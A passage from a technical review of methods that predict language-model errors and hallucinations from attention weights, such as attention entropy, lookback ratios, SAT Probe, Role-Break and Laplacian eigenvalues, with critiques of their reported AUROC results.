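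Checking this directly would require searching the training data for the facts behind each answer, and most developers don't publish that data. The group instead looked at whether attention narrows as a model learns. They used OLMo-2-1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes copies saved at different points in training, called checkpoints. They gave five checkpoints the same 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, along with the correct answers. For each question, they recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct answer and the trace in every head.

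They then ranked the questions by how much the log of that probability changed between consecutive checkpoints. The top 10% counted as learned, the bottom 10% as unlearned, and the middle 80% as controls. Over the four intervals, the trace fell by 0.0035 more on learned questions than on controls. The difference had the same sign in all four intervals and was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.8 × 10⁻¹²). The trace also fell further on questions where the probability rose more.

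Learning a fact seems to go along with slightly narrower attention, at least in this model. The difference is small on a scale from 0 to 1, and the unlearned questions looked like the controls. When the model got worse at a question, its attention didn't spread out again.

The test also compares the same question at different stages of training, whereas HeadEntropy has to compare different questions in one finished model. Some questions may require wide attention however well the model knows the answer, for instance because the relevant information is scattered over several sentences. Such differences could easily obscure a drop of 0.0035. The Allen Institute also publishes OLMo's training data, so another group could test the original claim by checking whether low-trace answers have more support in that data.

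### The gradient that the trace leaves out

How much training moves a head depends on two things: how responsive its weights are, and how hard the training signal pushes. The trace measures only the responsiveness. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the full expression for a single attention head. The gradient on the score for position k is

pₖ × (bₖ − b̄)

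where bₖ is the rate at which the model's loss (its prediction error in training) would rise if position k got more weight, and b̄ is the average of these values over all positions, weighted by attention. Training lowers the score of a position that is worse than this average and raises the score of one that is better.

The trace can mislead, as an invented example shows. In the focused row above, if b is 4 for the first position and 0 for the rest, the average is 3.4 and the gradient on the first score is 0.85 × 0.6, or 0.51. In the even row, if b is 0.4 for the first position and 0 for the rest, the average is 0.1 and the gradient is 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075. Training pushes the first score almost seven times as hard in the focused head, although that head has the smaller trace. If every position has the same b, the gradient is zero however the weight is spread, so a head that averages over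 a whole sentence can be as settled as one that picks out a single word.

Computing b requires the correct next token, so an error detector can't use it when the answer is unknown. The answers were known in the OLMo test, so the group could have measured the gradients, but it tracked only the trace and the probability of the answer.

Agarwal and colleagues' analysis supports part of the settling story. They describe a feedback loop in which a head gives more weight to a helpful position, and training then adjusts that position's value vector to be more useful to that head, which increases the weight further. This would tend to narrow attention over time. They say attention often stabilizes before the value vectors do, so a head could settle on which positions to attend to while the information it gets from them is still poor. Their experiments use small simulated tasks, so it is uncertain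 how far this applies to a large language model.

A head can also have low entropy because it is idle and puts, say, 85% of its weight on the start marker. Entropy doesn't depend on which token gets the weight, so entropy alone can't distinguish this head from one that puts 85% on the crucial word or on a misleading one.

### Building the classifier

Attention entropy can still be a useful predictor, since a classifier can use a correlation that nobody has explained. For each head, HeadEntropy computes the trace in the row of every answer token and averages the results. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so each answer becomes a list of 1,024 numbers. Ostmeier and colleagues fit a logistic regression to these lists. They discourage large coefficients with an L1 penalty, which is a constant times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

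They trained a separate classifier for each model and dataset, with up to 30,000 examples each. Besides TriviaQA, they used HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several supplied passages, and MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Most answers are short. TriviaQA answers average 7 to 10 tokens, so each feature summarizes only a few rows.

| Language model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MedMCQA |
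|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.874 | 0.891 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.892 | 0.848 | 0.911 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.877 | not tested | 0.860 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.879 | 0.858 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.908 | 0.828 | 0.879 |

The 14 AUROC scores for attention entropy average 0.867. The same kind of classifier averages 0.868 with hidden states from the final layer. It averages 0.818 with Lookback Lens features, which compare attention to the supplied text with attention to newly generated text. With ICR scores, which describe how information flows into the hidden state at each layer, it averages 0.767. Attention entropy therefore has no advantage over hidden states on familiar data, though it usually needs fewer numbers per answer.

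The lead over Lookback Lens is less consistent than the averages suggest. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, Lookback Lens is ahead, at 0.883 against 0.879. In the first version of the paper, which included the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and no Gemma model, the two methods' averages were only 0.02 apart, at 0.88 and 0.86.

### The odd results on medical questions

Llama's 0.739 on MedMCQA is far below every other score in the table. In the first version, the group suggested that the dataset's test questions differ from its training questions. When they tested Llama-3.2-3B on questions held out from the training portion, AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.79. (The table for Llama-3.1-8B repeats 15 of the same 16 numbers, so one of the two tables probably contains a copying error.) But the Qwen and Gemma models scored between 0.86 and 0.91 on the same test questions, so the explanation is incomplete.

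Alternatively, the high scores may be the unusual ones. Qwen and Gemma write out their reasoning before they answer, and Llama doesn't. The group stopped every output at 768 tokens and excluded answers that hit this limit from the training examples, but kept them in the test. A response that stops in the middle of its reasoning will almost always count as wrong, and it may be easy for a classifier to recognize because there is no proper answer to average over. The reasoning on MedMCQA takes 368 to 519 tokens on average, so some responses probably did hit the limit. If many did, the scores for Qwen and Gemma partly measure how well the classifier detects unfinished answers. Removing those answers from the test would show whether this is the case.

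### Other classifiers, averages and temperatures

Ostmeier and colleagues also tried more flexible classifiers on the same features: a small neural network with two hidden layers (an MLP) and the boosted-tree program XGBoost. Over the 14 combinations in the table, the MLP averages 0.856 and XGBoost 0.848, so the extra flexibility didn't help.

The paper's claim that the choice of classifier changes AUROC by at most a few points is true for most combinations of model and dataset, but not all. For Gemma on HotpotQA, the MLP scores 0.650, compared with 0.828 for logistic regression. Without that case, the two classifiers are about equal. XGBoost also loses almost 0.10 on MedMCQA with the smallest Qwen model.

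The features also depend on how the method combines values across an answer's tokens. Using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the group compared taking the average, largest or smallest value for each head. The average always had the best AUROC or tied for best. The largest value usually came within 0.02 of the average, but on MedMCQA with Qwen3-8B, the average scored 0.95, the largest value 0.87 and the smallest 0.73.

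A further test raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The classifiers had been trained on answers generated at a temperature close to 0, where the model nearly always takes its most probable token. On answers generated at temperature 1, AUROC stayed about the same or rose on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. On MedMCQA it fell from 0.74 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.94 to 0.70 for Qwen. The language models' accuracy on MedMCQA also dropped sharply, to 18% and 12%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of the responses probably failed to name a valid option. The classifiers were therefore tested on a kind of error that was rarer in their training examples.

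These extra tests also raise a question about the main results, because the standard version of HeadEntropy scores differently across the paper's tables.

| Language model and dataset | Classifier comparison | Token-averaging test | Temperature test (near 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.879 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 0.858 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | 0.739 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
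| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.892 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.848 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 0.911 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The scores in the first column match the reported average of 0.867, and most of the others are higher. The token-averaging scores probably come from older runs, because they already appeared in the first version of the paper, when the group trained on 50,000 examples per dataset. The larger training sets alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because the group found that performance levels off at around 10,000 examples. Whatever the cause, the method's score on the same model and dataset can differ by 0.06, which is more than its average lead over Lookback Lens.

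### Does wide attention always mean a wrong answer?

According to the settling argument, wider attention should make an error more likely. The trained classifier doesn't test this, because logistic regression can give each head a positive or a negative coefficient. In the first version, Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledged that their theory didn't fully explain why some heads count in favour of a correct answer and others against it. A plain average over all heads does use the predicted direction, and it reaches 0.736 without training, though results vary widely between models.

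In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) found a pattern that fits the prediction less well. He used almost the same method, an L1-penalized logistic regression on one averaged number per head. That number is log T − H₁, where T is the number of positions the head can attend to. It measures how far the attention is from uniform, so a high value means narrow attention.

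| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

These AUROC scores confirm that the spread of attention helps predict correctness in other models and on other tasks. The scores also depend considerably on the set-up. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, Ostmeier and colleagues report 0.924 and van Dijk reports 0.835, although they use similar features. The two studies differ in sample size and in how they match answers to the references, among other things.

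To find the direction of the difference, van Dijk compared each answer's most extreme values instead of the averages. Wrong answers had more cases of very narrow attention than correct ones, and the gap was widest at the 99th percentile. He suggests that some errors come from misplaced confidence, where a head concentrates on a misleading token. Such a head would look well trained under the settling argument.

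The two findings can both be true, since an answer can have wide attention on average and a few points where it is very narrow. Replacing each head's average with its maximum lowered AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.858 to 0.795, so the extremes alone are a worse predictor. But a rule that always treats narrow attention as a good sign will miss confident errors, which users are least likely to notice.

The signal doesn't depend on a few heads, evidently because many heads carry overlapping information. After van Dijk removed the 50 heads with the largest coefficients from the classifier's input, AUROC was 0.872, slightly higher than before. Among the layer groups, dropping the middle third of the layers reduced AUROC the most, but only to 0.844. No head was selected by the penalty on all four datasets, which suggests that a classifier's coefficients reflect its training data as well as the language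 model.

His evidence about where in an answer the signal lies is weaker. Among the 1% of words with the narrowest attention, 73% were names of people, places and the like, but such names made up 67% of all the generated words (961 of 1,445). Because that 1% is only about 14 words, the excess of names could well be due to chance.

### Calibration

In the first version of their paper, Ostmeier and colleagues also measured calibration, using 30 groups of predictions. HeadEntropy had the lowest calibration error overall, often well below 0.10. The logistic regressions on hidden states and Lookback Lens features also did well, usually with errors below 0.17. All of these methods were better calibrated than scores taken directly from the model's outputs. Van Dijk also found low calibration errors on GSM8K, between 0.04 and 0.06.

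The good calibration is largely due to logistic regression, which fits its probabilities to the share of correct answers in the training examples. It can't be expected to hold when that share changes. Llama's accuracy on MedMCQA fell from 50% to 18% at the higher temperature, so a classifier trained on the original answers would tend to greatly overestimate the chance that the new ones were correct. The revised paper reports only AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the calibration results hold for the new set of models.

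### Predicting errors before the model answers

In the first version, Ostmeier and colleagues also tested whether attention to the question can predict an error before the model has written anything. A system could then save computation by passing difficult questions straight to a stronger model. They trained classifiers only on the tokens of the question and any accompanying text. Averaged over five models, AUROC was 0.74 with attention entropy and 0.63 with hidden states. The revision omits this result.

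| Dataset | Attention entropy, question only | Hidden states, question only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| MedMCQA | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| HotpotQA | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The low score on HotpotQA may be related to the length of its prompts, which exceed 1,200 tokens. Averaging over so many rows could hide what happens in the few that matter.

The group observed that prediction from the question seemed to improve with model size, from 0.72 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.81 for Qwen3-32B, but most of the largest model's apparent advantage disappears when the models are compared on the same datasets. The group's averages by model and by dataset agree only if the 32B figure leaves out HotpotQA, the hardest of the three datasets. On the other two, the remaining four models average about 0.78.

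van Dijk obtained a similar result independently. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.767 with the prompt alone, 0.871 with the answer alone and 0.822 with both averaged together. He takes this as a sign that some errors begin with the prompt, for example because it is ambiguous.

A simpler explanation is that some questions are harder than others, just as some code may be harder for StarCoder2 to complete. The question-only classifier makes its prediction before the model answers, so it can only estimate whether the model tends to get that kind of question wrong. Testing a classifier that receives only the words of the question would show how well the wording alone predicts whether the model answers correctly.

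The same point applies to the answer-level scores. In the first version, AUROC was 0.74 from the question and 0.88 from the answer, so a classifier could get well over half of the improvement over guessing before the model had produced any tokens. A high AUROC across many different questions therefore doesn't show that attention entropy can separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which is what someone would need to choose the best of five generated answers. One way to test this would be to sample several answers to each question and compare scores only within each set.

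## Predicting errors from where attention goes

Attention entropy does not measure which tokens get the weight, so other methods sort the positions in a text into groups, such as the key words of a question or a supplied document, and measure how much weight each head gives to a group. Researchers must decide in advance which positions belong to which group, and that decision limits each method to predicting a particular kind of error.

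### Attention to the key words of a question

*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) treats a factual question as a set of constraints that a correct answer must satisfy. For example, a request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints, the author and the dates. The paper's method, SAT Probe, estimates whether the model's answer will satisfy each constraint.

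The researchers mark the tokens that state a constraint. They then look at the last position of the prompt, T, where the model is about to begin its answer. For every head h in every layer l, the feature is the largest weight that this position gives to any token c of the constraint:

a(l, h) = max over c of weight(T, c)

They take the maximum because the informative part of a name isn't always in the same place. With the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., most of the attention went to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr.". A logistic regression with an L1 penalty uses the features from all heads and layers to estimate the probability that the answer will satisfy the constraint.

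If a question has several constraints, the method multiplies their probabilities. An estimate of 0.9 for the author and 0.4 for the dates gives the Hemingway answer a 0.36 chance of being correct.

The group tested this on over 40,000 prompts from ten datasets, using Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Seven datasets have one constraint per question and three have two. The obvious baseline is the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the three model sizes.

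| Question | Confidence | SAT Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year of a basketball player | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Founding year of a football team | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Director of a film | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Performer of a song | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Location of a headquarters | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Citizenship | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mother tongue | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
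| Book by author and date | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Nobel laureate born in a given city | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Word with given first and last letters | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Confidence predicts errors better than attention does on six of the ten datasets, and it needs no marked tokens. But combining the two usually works better than confidence alone, so attention to the constraints adds some information that confidence lacks. The score for mother tongues is suspiciously high. The labelling rule checks only whether the answer's first tokens match the reference, so the failures may share a simple feature, such as continuing the sentence without naming a language.

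SAT Probe can also indicate which part of a question the model will get wrong, whereas confidence is a single number for the whole answer. For words produced by the 70B model, the probe's AUROC was 0.88 for predicting errors in the first letter and 0.75 for the last.

Much of the signal probably reflects how familiar the model is with the person or thing in the question. Yuksekgonul and colleagues could predict a basketball player's fame from the attention weights alone, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. They measured fame by the number of links on the player's Wikidata page. Fame by itself predicted the 70B model's errors on football teams with an AUROC of 0.76, almost the same as SAT Probe's 0.77. SAT Probe's features also come from before the first token of the answer, so, like the question-only version of HeadEntropy, it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

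Predicting an error early can save computation. The group fitted probes to the attention weights from only the first part of the network, to see whether the model could stop before its last layer when an error was likely. With the 7B and 13B models, the probes' average performance didn't drop, and stopping early would halve the running time on questions the model gets wrong for most datasets. With the 70B model, the predictions got slightly worse.

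On the 7B model, a single probe for all seven one-constraint datasets scored within 0.03 of the separate probes. On the 70B model, using the single probe lowered the score on songs from 0.79 to 0.69. Even a general probe would need the constraint tokens to be identified, which is easy when every prompt follows a template and harder with ordinary questions. These results date from 2023 and come from a family of models that is now old. HeadEntropy and van Dijk's method have since predicted correctness on newer models without needing the constraints to be marked.

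### The lookback ratio

When a model works from a supplied text, the software already knows where the prompt ends and the answer begins. *Lookback Lens* uses this boundary to detect contextual hallucinations. For each head and each new token, it compares the average weight on a prompt token with the average weight on a token the model has already generated:

lookback ratio = average(prompt) / (average(prompt) + average(generated))

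Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens, the model has written 10, and a head puts 60% of its weight on the prompt and 40% on the new text. The average weights per token are 0.6 / 200 = 0.003 and 0.4 / 10 = 0.04, so the ratio is 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.04), or 0.07. If the split changes to 90% and 10%, the averages become 0.0045 and 0.01, and the ratio rises to 0.31.

Because the formula uses averages, the ratio also depends on length. Once the model has written 40 tokens, the original split of 60% and 40% gives 0.003 / 0.013, or 0.23. The ratio therefore rises over the course of an answer even if the head keeps dividing its weight in the same way. At the first token there is no generated text to attend to, so *LEMON* (2026), a later paper on monitoring language models, sets the second average to 0, which makes the ratio 1 for every head.

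The method averages each head's ratios over a stretch of text and feeds the results, 1,024 numbers for Llama-2-7B, to a logistic regression. The training data came from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which summarized 1,000 news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and answered 2,655 questions from Natural Questions using documents. GPT-4o labeled the unsupported passages, and people agreed with its labels in 97% of 70 sampled summaries.

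The researchers measured the classifier's AUROC on passages whose boundaries GPT-4o had marked, and on a sliding window of eight tokens. A detector in real use would need something like the window, because no one will have marked where a hallucination starts.

| Training data | Test data | Marked passages | Eight-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Other questions | 0.912 | 0.871 |
| Questions | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.661 |
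| Summaries | Other summaries | 0.888 | 0.853 |
| Summaries | Questions | 0.820 | 0.660 |

The abstract's claim that the detector transfers across tasks holds well for marked passages. With windows, its score of 0.66 is better than guessing but too low for a detector used alone. A classifier using hidden states from layer 28 did even worse across tasks, scoring 0.577 and 0.588, although it scored 0.95 or more on windows from its own task.

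More attention to the source counts in favour of the text for heads with positive coefficients and against it for heads with negative ones. Classifiers that used only one kind of head did worse than classifiers that used the same number of heads drawn from both kinds. The researchers suggest that the heads with negative coefficients may help to keep the new text consistent with itself, but they didn't test this. The signal is also spread over many heads. On marked passages, a classifier trained on questions and tested on summaries scored 0.712 with the 10 heads that had the largest coefficients, 0.828 with the top 100, and 0.853 with all 1,024.

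### Choosing between continuations

*Lookback Lens* also tests whether the classifier can choose among several continuations of the same text. Every candidate is based on the same article, so differences in difficulty between articles can't help the classifier. The software samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, keeps the one the classifier scores highest, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

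The attention classifier, trained only on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, was tested on articles from XSum, another news collection. When the model always took its most probable token, GPT-4o judged 49.0% of its summaries correct. Using the classifier to choose among samples raised this to 58.6%. Three hidden-state classifiers used the same way reached only 47.5% to 48.9%, so the extra sampling can't explain the improvement. A separate text-checking model, trained on roughly 731,000 examples, did about as well as the attention classifier, at 59.0%.

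The evidence from Natural Questions is much weaker. The attention classifier raised accuracy from 71.2% to 74.2%, but the hidden-state classifiers reached 73.0% to 73.9%. Most of the attention classifier's gain might come from sampling several candidates and discarding some bad ones.

### From a 7B model to a 13B model

The same researchers tried to use the 7B model's classifier on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600 heads instead of 1,024. To account for the difference, they used a linear regression to estimate each 7B head's ratio from the ratios of all the 13B heads. To fit the regression, they ran both models on the same text, written by the 7B model.

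The next table compares this borrowed classifier with one trained directly on the 13B model, using marked passages.

| Training data | Test data | Trained on 13B | Borrowed from 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Summaries | 0.840 | 0.735 |
| Summaries | Questions | 0.843 | 0.782 |
| Questions | Other questions | 0.933 | 0.806 |

The borrowed classifier scores 0.06 to 0.13 lower, which is a substantial loss, although the paper calls it slight. The gap nearly disappears with windows, where both classifiers score between 0.58 and 0.64. The transfer saves labelling because the regression between the models can be fitted without labels for which passages are supported. It still requires access to both models' attention, and the two models belong to the same family.

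### Counting only the retrieved passage

The lookback ratio treats the whole prompt as context, which usually includes more than the source document, such as the user's question and any start marker or general instructions. A head that puts 40% of its weight on the start marker and instructions and 20% on the document would have the same ratio as a head that puts 60% on the document.

Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, look only at the passage that the answer should rely on. They had retrieval-augmented generation in mind, where software finds a relevant passage and inserts it into the prompt, so its position is known. The target is again contextual hallucination. They tried four ways to reduce a head's weights on the passage to one number:

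- Sum adds the weights up. It would be 0.2 for the first head in the example and 0.6 for the second.
- Entropy measures how widely the weight spreads over the passage.
- CosSim measures how similar the head's weights are to those of the other heads in its layer.
- JS-Div measures how far the head's distribution is from the average distribution in its layer.

They also changed when they read the attention weights. While a model is choosing a token, its weights are the same whichever token the software picks, so the group reads them one step later, when the chosen token is part of the text and can affect the weights.

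Their retest of *Lookback Lens* on Llama-2-7B gave mixed results. They retrained its classifier with their own prompts and used eight-token windows. Their main result is in the Sum column with selected heads, and the last column uses every head.

| Training data | Test data | Lookback ratio | Sum, selected heads | Sum, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 0.752 | 0.723 | 0.727 |
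| Natural Questions | XSum | 0.643 | 0.670 | 0.582 |
| Natural Questions | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.681 | 0.710 | 0.697 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | 0.700 | 0.706 | 0.705 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | HotpotQA | 0.523 | 0.724 | 0.722 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Natural Questions | 0.521 | 0.660 | 0.660 |

The lookback ratio's transfer from questions to summaries held up, but its transfer from summaries to questions almost disappeared. The original paper reported 0.660 for CNN/Daily Mail to Natural Questions, compared with 0.521 in the replication. The original paper's released classifiers did no better, at 0.506. Matys and colleagues suspect that including the whole prompt makes the ratio sensitive to the task's wording. This fits the pattern, since summary requests and questions have different instructions around the source.

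Their improvement is partly due to how they chose the heads. They compared several selection rules and reported the one that did best across the three test sets, so those sets aren't an independent test of the method. On XSum, Sum beats the lookback ratio with the selected heads but does worse than it with every head. The large lead when transferring from summaries to questions doesn't depend on the selection.

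The group also tested Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-2-9B. Overall, JS-Div worked best on Llama and Phi, and Sum worked best on Gemma. The group recommends Sum as the default because it is fast and the most stable. For most models and datasets, the majority of heads gave the passage more weight when the text was supported than when it was hallucinated. GPT-4o provided the labels, and its agreement with a human expert on 75 samples was 0.7 (Cohen's κ).

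The figures in the 2024 paper should therefore count as early results from one old model with one set of prompts. Summing attention over the passage is the better-supported choice when the task may change, but Ostmeier and colleagues found that attention entropy was, on average, a stronger predictor of whether an answer was correct.

### Descriptions of pictures

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text. They turn a picture into a series of tokens and place them in the prompt, where attention heads can attend to them as they do to words. The picture takes the role of the document, and a typical hallucination is a mention of an object that isn't in the picture.

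Low attention to the image is an obvious warning sign. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, instead measure attention to the description so far, which they call the preliminary output. A model that has mentioned a table and plates might add a bottle because bottles often appear in such sentences. For an object's name at position k, the Prelim Attention Score is

PAS = (1 / H) Σₕ Σⱼ weightₕ(k, j)

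where j runs over the tokens generated before the name, and h runs over the H heads of the first layer. A higher score means a higher risk of hallucination. The formula needs no training.

The group asked three 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, to describe pictures from MSCOCO and Pascal VOC. They checked the objects in each description against the dataset's list for that picture. The lists cover only 80 kinds of object in MSCOCO and 20 in Pascal VOC. PAS had an average AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.803 for an earlier score based on attention to the image. Nearly all of the lead comes from Shikra, since on the other two models PAS averages 0.851 and the earlier score 0.842.

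The choice of the first layer raises doubts about what PAS measures. No earlier layer has mixed information between positions, so the hidden state for "bottle" that enters the first layer is the same whatever the picture shows. Each word added to the description is another position that can take attention weight from the rest of the prompt, so PAS should tend to rise as the description gets longer. If these models also invent more objects late in a description, the score could work largely by measuring how late an object appears.

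The group's comparison fits this explanation. In the first layer on MSCOCO, attention to the preliminary output averaged 0.848, but attention to the instructions reached 0.847 and attention to the start marker 0.835, both with the direction reversed. Neither the instructions nor the marker contains anything about the picture. A score that simply counts the preceding words would show whether the explanation is right, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

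A separate experiment supports the broader idea that invented objects depend less on the image. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues kept the description so far but replaced the picture with others. They compared the model's raw score for the object's name given the real picture with its average score across the replacements. When the real picture raised the score only a little, the object was more likely to be a hallucination, and this difference detected hallucinations with an average AUROC of 0.822. The method tests dependence on the image more directly, but it requires an extra run of the model for each replacement picture.

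### Comparing each head with its usual behaviour

PAS averages over heads and assumes that a shift in attention in one direction is always a bad sign. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, found that neither simplification works well in general. Within a single model, more attention to the image went with hallucination in some heads and with accurate text in others. The typical direction of this relationship also changed between picture descriptions and yes/no questions.

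They divide each head's attention among four sources: the system prompt (general instructions to the model), the image, the user's text and the model's own output. From words that match the picture, they calculate the head's usual share for each source and how much the share normally varies. The deviation for a new word is

deviation = (current share − usual share) / usual variation

For example, if a head usually gives the image 50% of its weight with a standard deviation of 5 points, and now gives it 35%, its deviation is −3. The group calls a head's usual division of weight its faithful role, and calls the departures that accompany hallucinations Role-Break. The final detector first converts the four shares into three log-ratios, since the shares add up to 1 and only three are independent. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, so a logistic regression receives 3,072 features per word.

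The idea of a usual role makes the features easier to interpret but probably adds little accuracy. Subtracting one constant from a feature and dividing by another doesn't change the information in it, and logistic regression can compensate for both. In the group's own breakdown, keeping the heads separate was the only step that mattered much.

The detector's average AUROC across six models and four benchmarks was 0.932. The table compares the detector with the probability of the word itself, averaged over the six models.

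| Benchmark | Word probability | Role-Break |
|---|---|---|
| POPE (yes/no questions about objects) | 0.880 | 0.965 |
| AMBER (also attributes and relations) | 0.805 | 0.974 |
| M-HalDetect (descriptions with expert labels) | 0.492 | 0.844 |
| MSCOCO descriptions | 0.523 | 0.946 |

The POPE result is especially informative because the group fed the model both "Yes" and "No" as answers to each question and labelled the false one a hallucination. Since every question had one right and one wrong answer, question difficulty can't explain the score. A classifier given only the word "Yes" or "No" scored exactly at chance. However, the labels record whether a supplied answer is true, not whether the model would have made the mistake. A head may also respond to the low probability the model assigns to an answer, and using that probability alone as the predictor already scores 0.880.

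When Wang and colleagues examined the deviations, they paired each hallucinated word with an accurate one from a similar position and still found consistent differences. Removing the normal trends with position changed their two measures of consistency by only about 0.03. These checks concern only the deviations, so they don't show what the detector's AUROC on descriptions would be among words at the same position.

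The group sorted LLaVA's hallucinated words by how attention deviated from the usual and found three types. In the first, the heads attended unusually little to the image, as the simple explanation would predict. In the second, they attended unusually strongly to the model's own output, as in PAS. In the third, they attended to the image more than usual, so a detector that only checks for low attention to the image would tend to miss these errors.

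The detector also worked on Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model in which only 8 of the 32 layers use full attention. It used just 384 features on this model and scored 0.977 on POPE. On MSCOCO descriptions it scored 0.960, slightly below the 0.974 of a much larger detector that uses the heads' output vectors.

Setting up Role-Break requires the boundaries of the four sources, which the software already has, and labelled words, which must come from people or existing annotations. A few hundred labelled examples of each class gave most of the full performance. For yes/no questions, the group then reversed the model's answer whenever the detector flagged it. This raised macro-F1, which weights "yes" and "no" equally, by an average of 2.8 points on POPE and 7.0 on AMBER. The detector was trained on labelled questions from the same benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from learning patterns specific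 to them. The group also cautions that the attention shifts could cause the hallucination, result from it or partly correct it.

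## Predicting errors from the attention matrix treated as a graph

Several methods treat an attention pattern as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. Each token is a node, and the attention weight from one token to another is the strength of the edge between them. These methods describe how all the tokens in a text are connected, without first sorting them into groups.

A graph keeps information that an average loses. Here are two invented attention patterns for the same three tokens, A, B and C:

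| Position | Pattern 1: weight on A, B, C | Pattern 2: weight on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| C | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |

C attends mostly to B in the first pattern and to A in the second. Each row contains the same numbers in both patterns, so its attention entropy is the same and HeadEntropy could not distinguish them. Their graphs differ because the strong edges join different tokens.

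A 1,000-token text gives a graph of about half a million edges in each attention head, so every graph method has to reduce that graph to a short list of numbers.

### Eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* presents LapEigvals, a method that summarizes each graph with a standard tool called the Laplacian. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues published it at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2025.

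The Laplacian is a table computed from the attention matrix A:

L = D − A

D is a diagonal matrix whose entry for token i is the average attention weight that token i gets from itself and all later tokens.

The method then takes the eigenvalues of L. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a factor by which the matrix stretches some vector without turning it off its line. Finding eigenvalues usually takes a lot of computation, but here it takes almost none. The upper right of A is empty, and so is that of L. The eigenvalues of such a triangular matrix are simply the numbers on its diagonal:

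eigenvalue of token i = average weight received by i − weight that i gives itself

For pattern 1, the calculation is:

| Token | Average weight received | Weight on itself | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.70 | 1.0 | −0.30 |
| B | (0.1 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Pattern 2 has eigenvalues −0.13, 0.05 and 0. The largest eigenvalue is 0.30 in pattern 1 and 0.05 in pattern 2, so LapEigvals can distinguish two patterns that entropy can't.

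The full method has four steps:

1. Record the attention pattern of every head over the whole text, including the prompt.
2. Compute the eigenvalues for each head, sort them and keep the k largest. With k = 100 and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 102,400 numbers per answer.
3. Reduce these to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of features that vary most between examples.
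4. Feed the 512 numbers to a logistic regression.

Sorting the eigenvalues discards the information about which token each one came from. A large value shows that later tokens attend heavily to some token, which could be the crucial name or a comma. The eigenvalues also don't depend on which later tokens attend to a given token, as long as the average attention it receives from them stays the same.

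That weakens the group's reason for using the Laplacian. They suspected that hallucinations come from bottlenecks in the flow of information, and Laplacian eigenvalues can help reveal such bottlenecks in other graphs. When a graph has two-way edges, each eigenvalue depends on the whole pattern of connections. Because the matrix here is triangular, each eigenvalue depends only on one token's average and that token's weight on itself, so LapEigvals is a list of simple token statistics.

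### How well the eigenvalues predict errors

The February 2025 version of the paper tests Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5 on six question sets, ranging from 817 questions in TruthfulQA to 10,000 in HaluEval. GPT-4o mini compared each answer with the reference and labelled it correct, incorrect or a refusal. The group discarded the refusals, trained on 80% of the remaining answers and tested on the other 20%.

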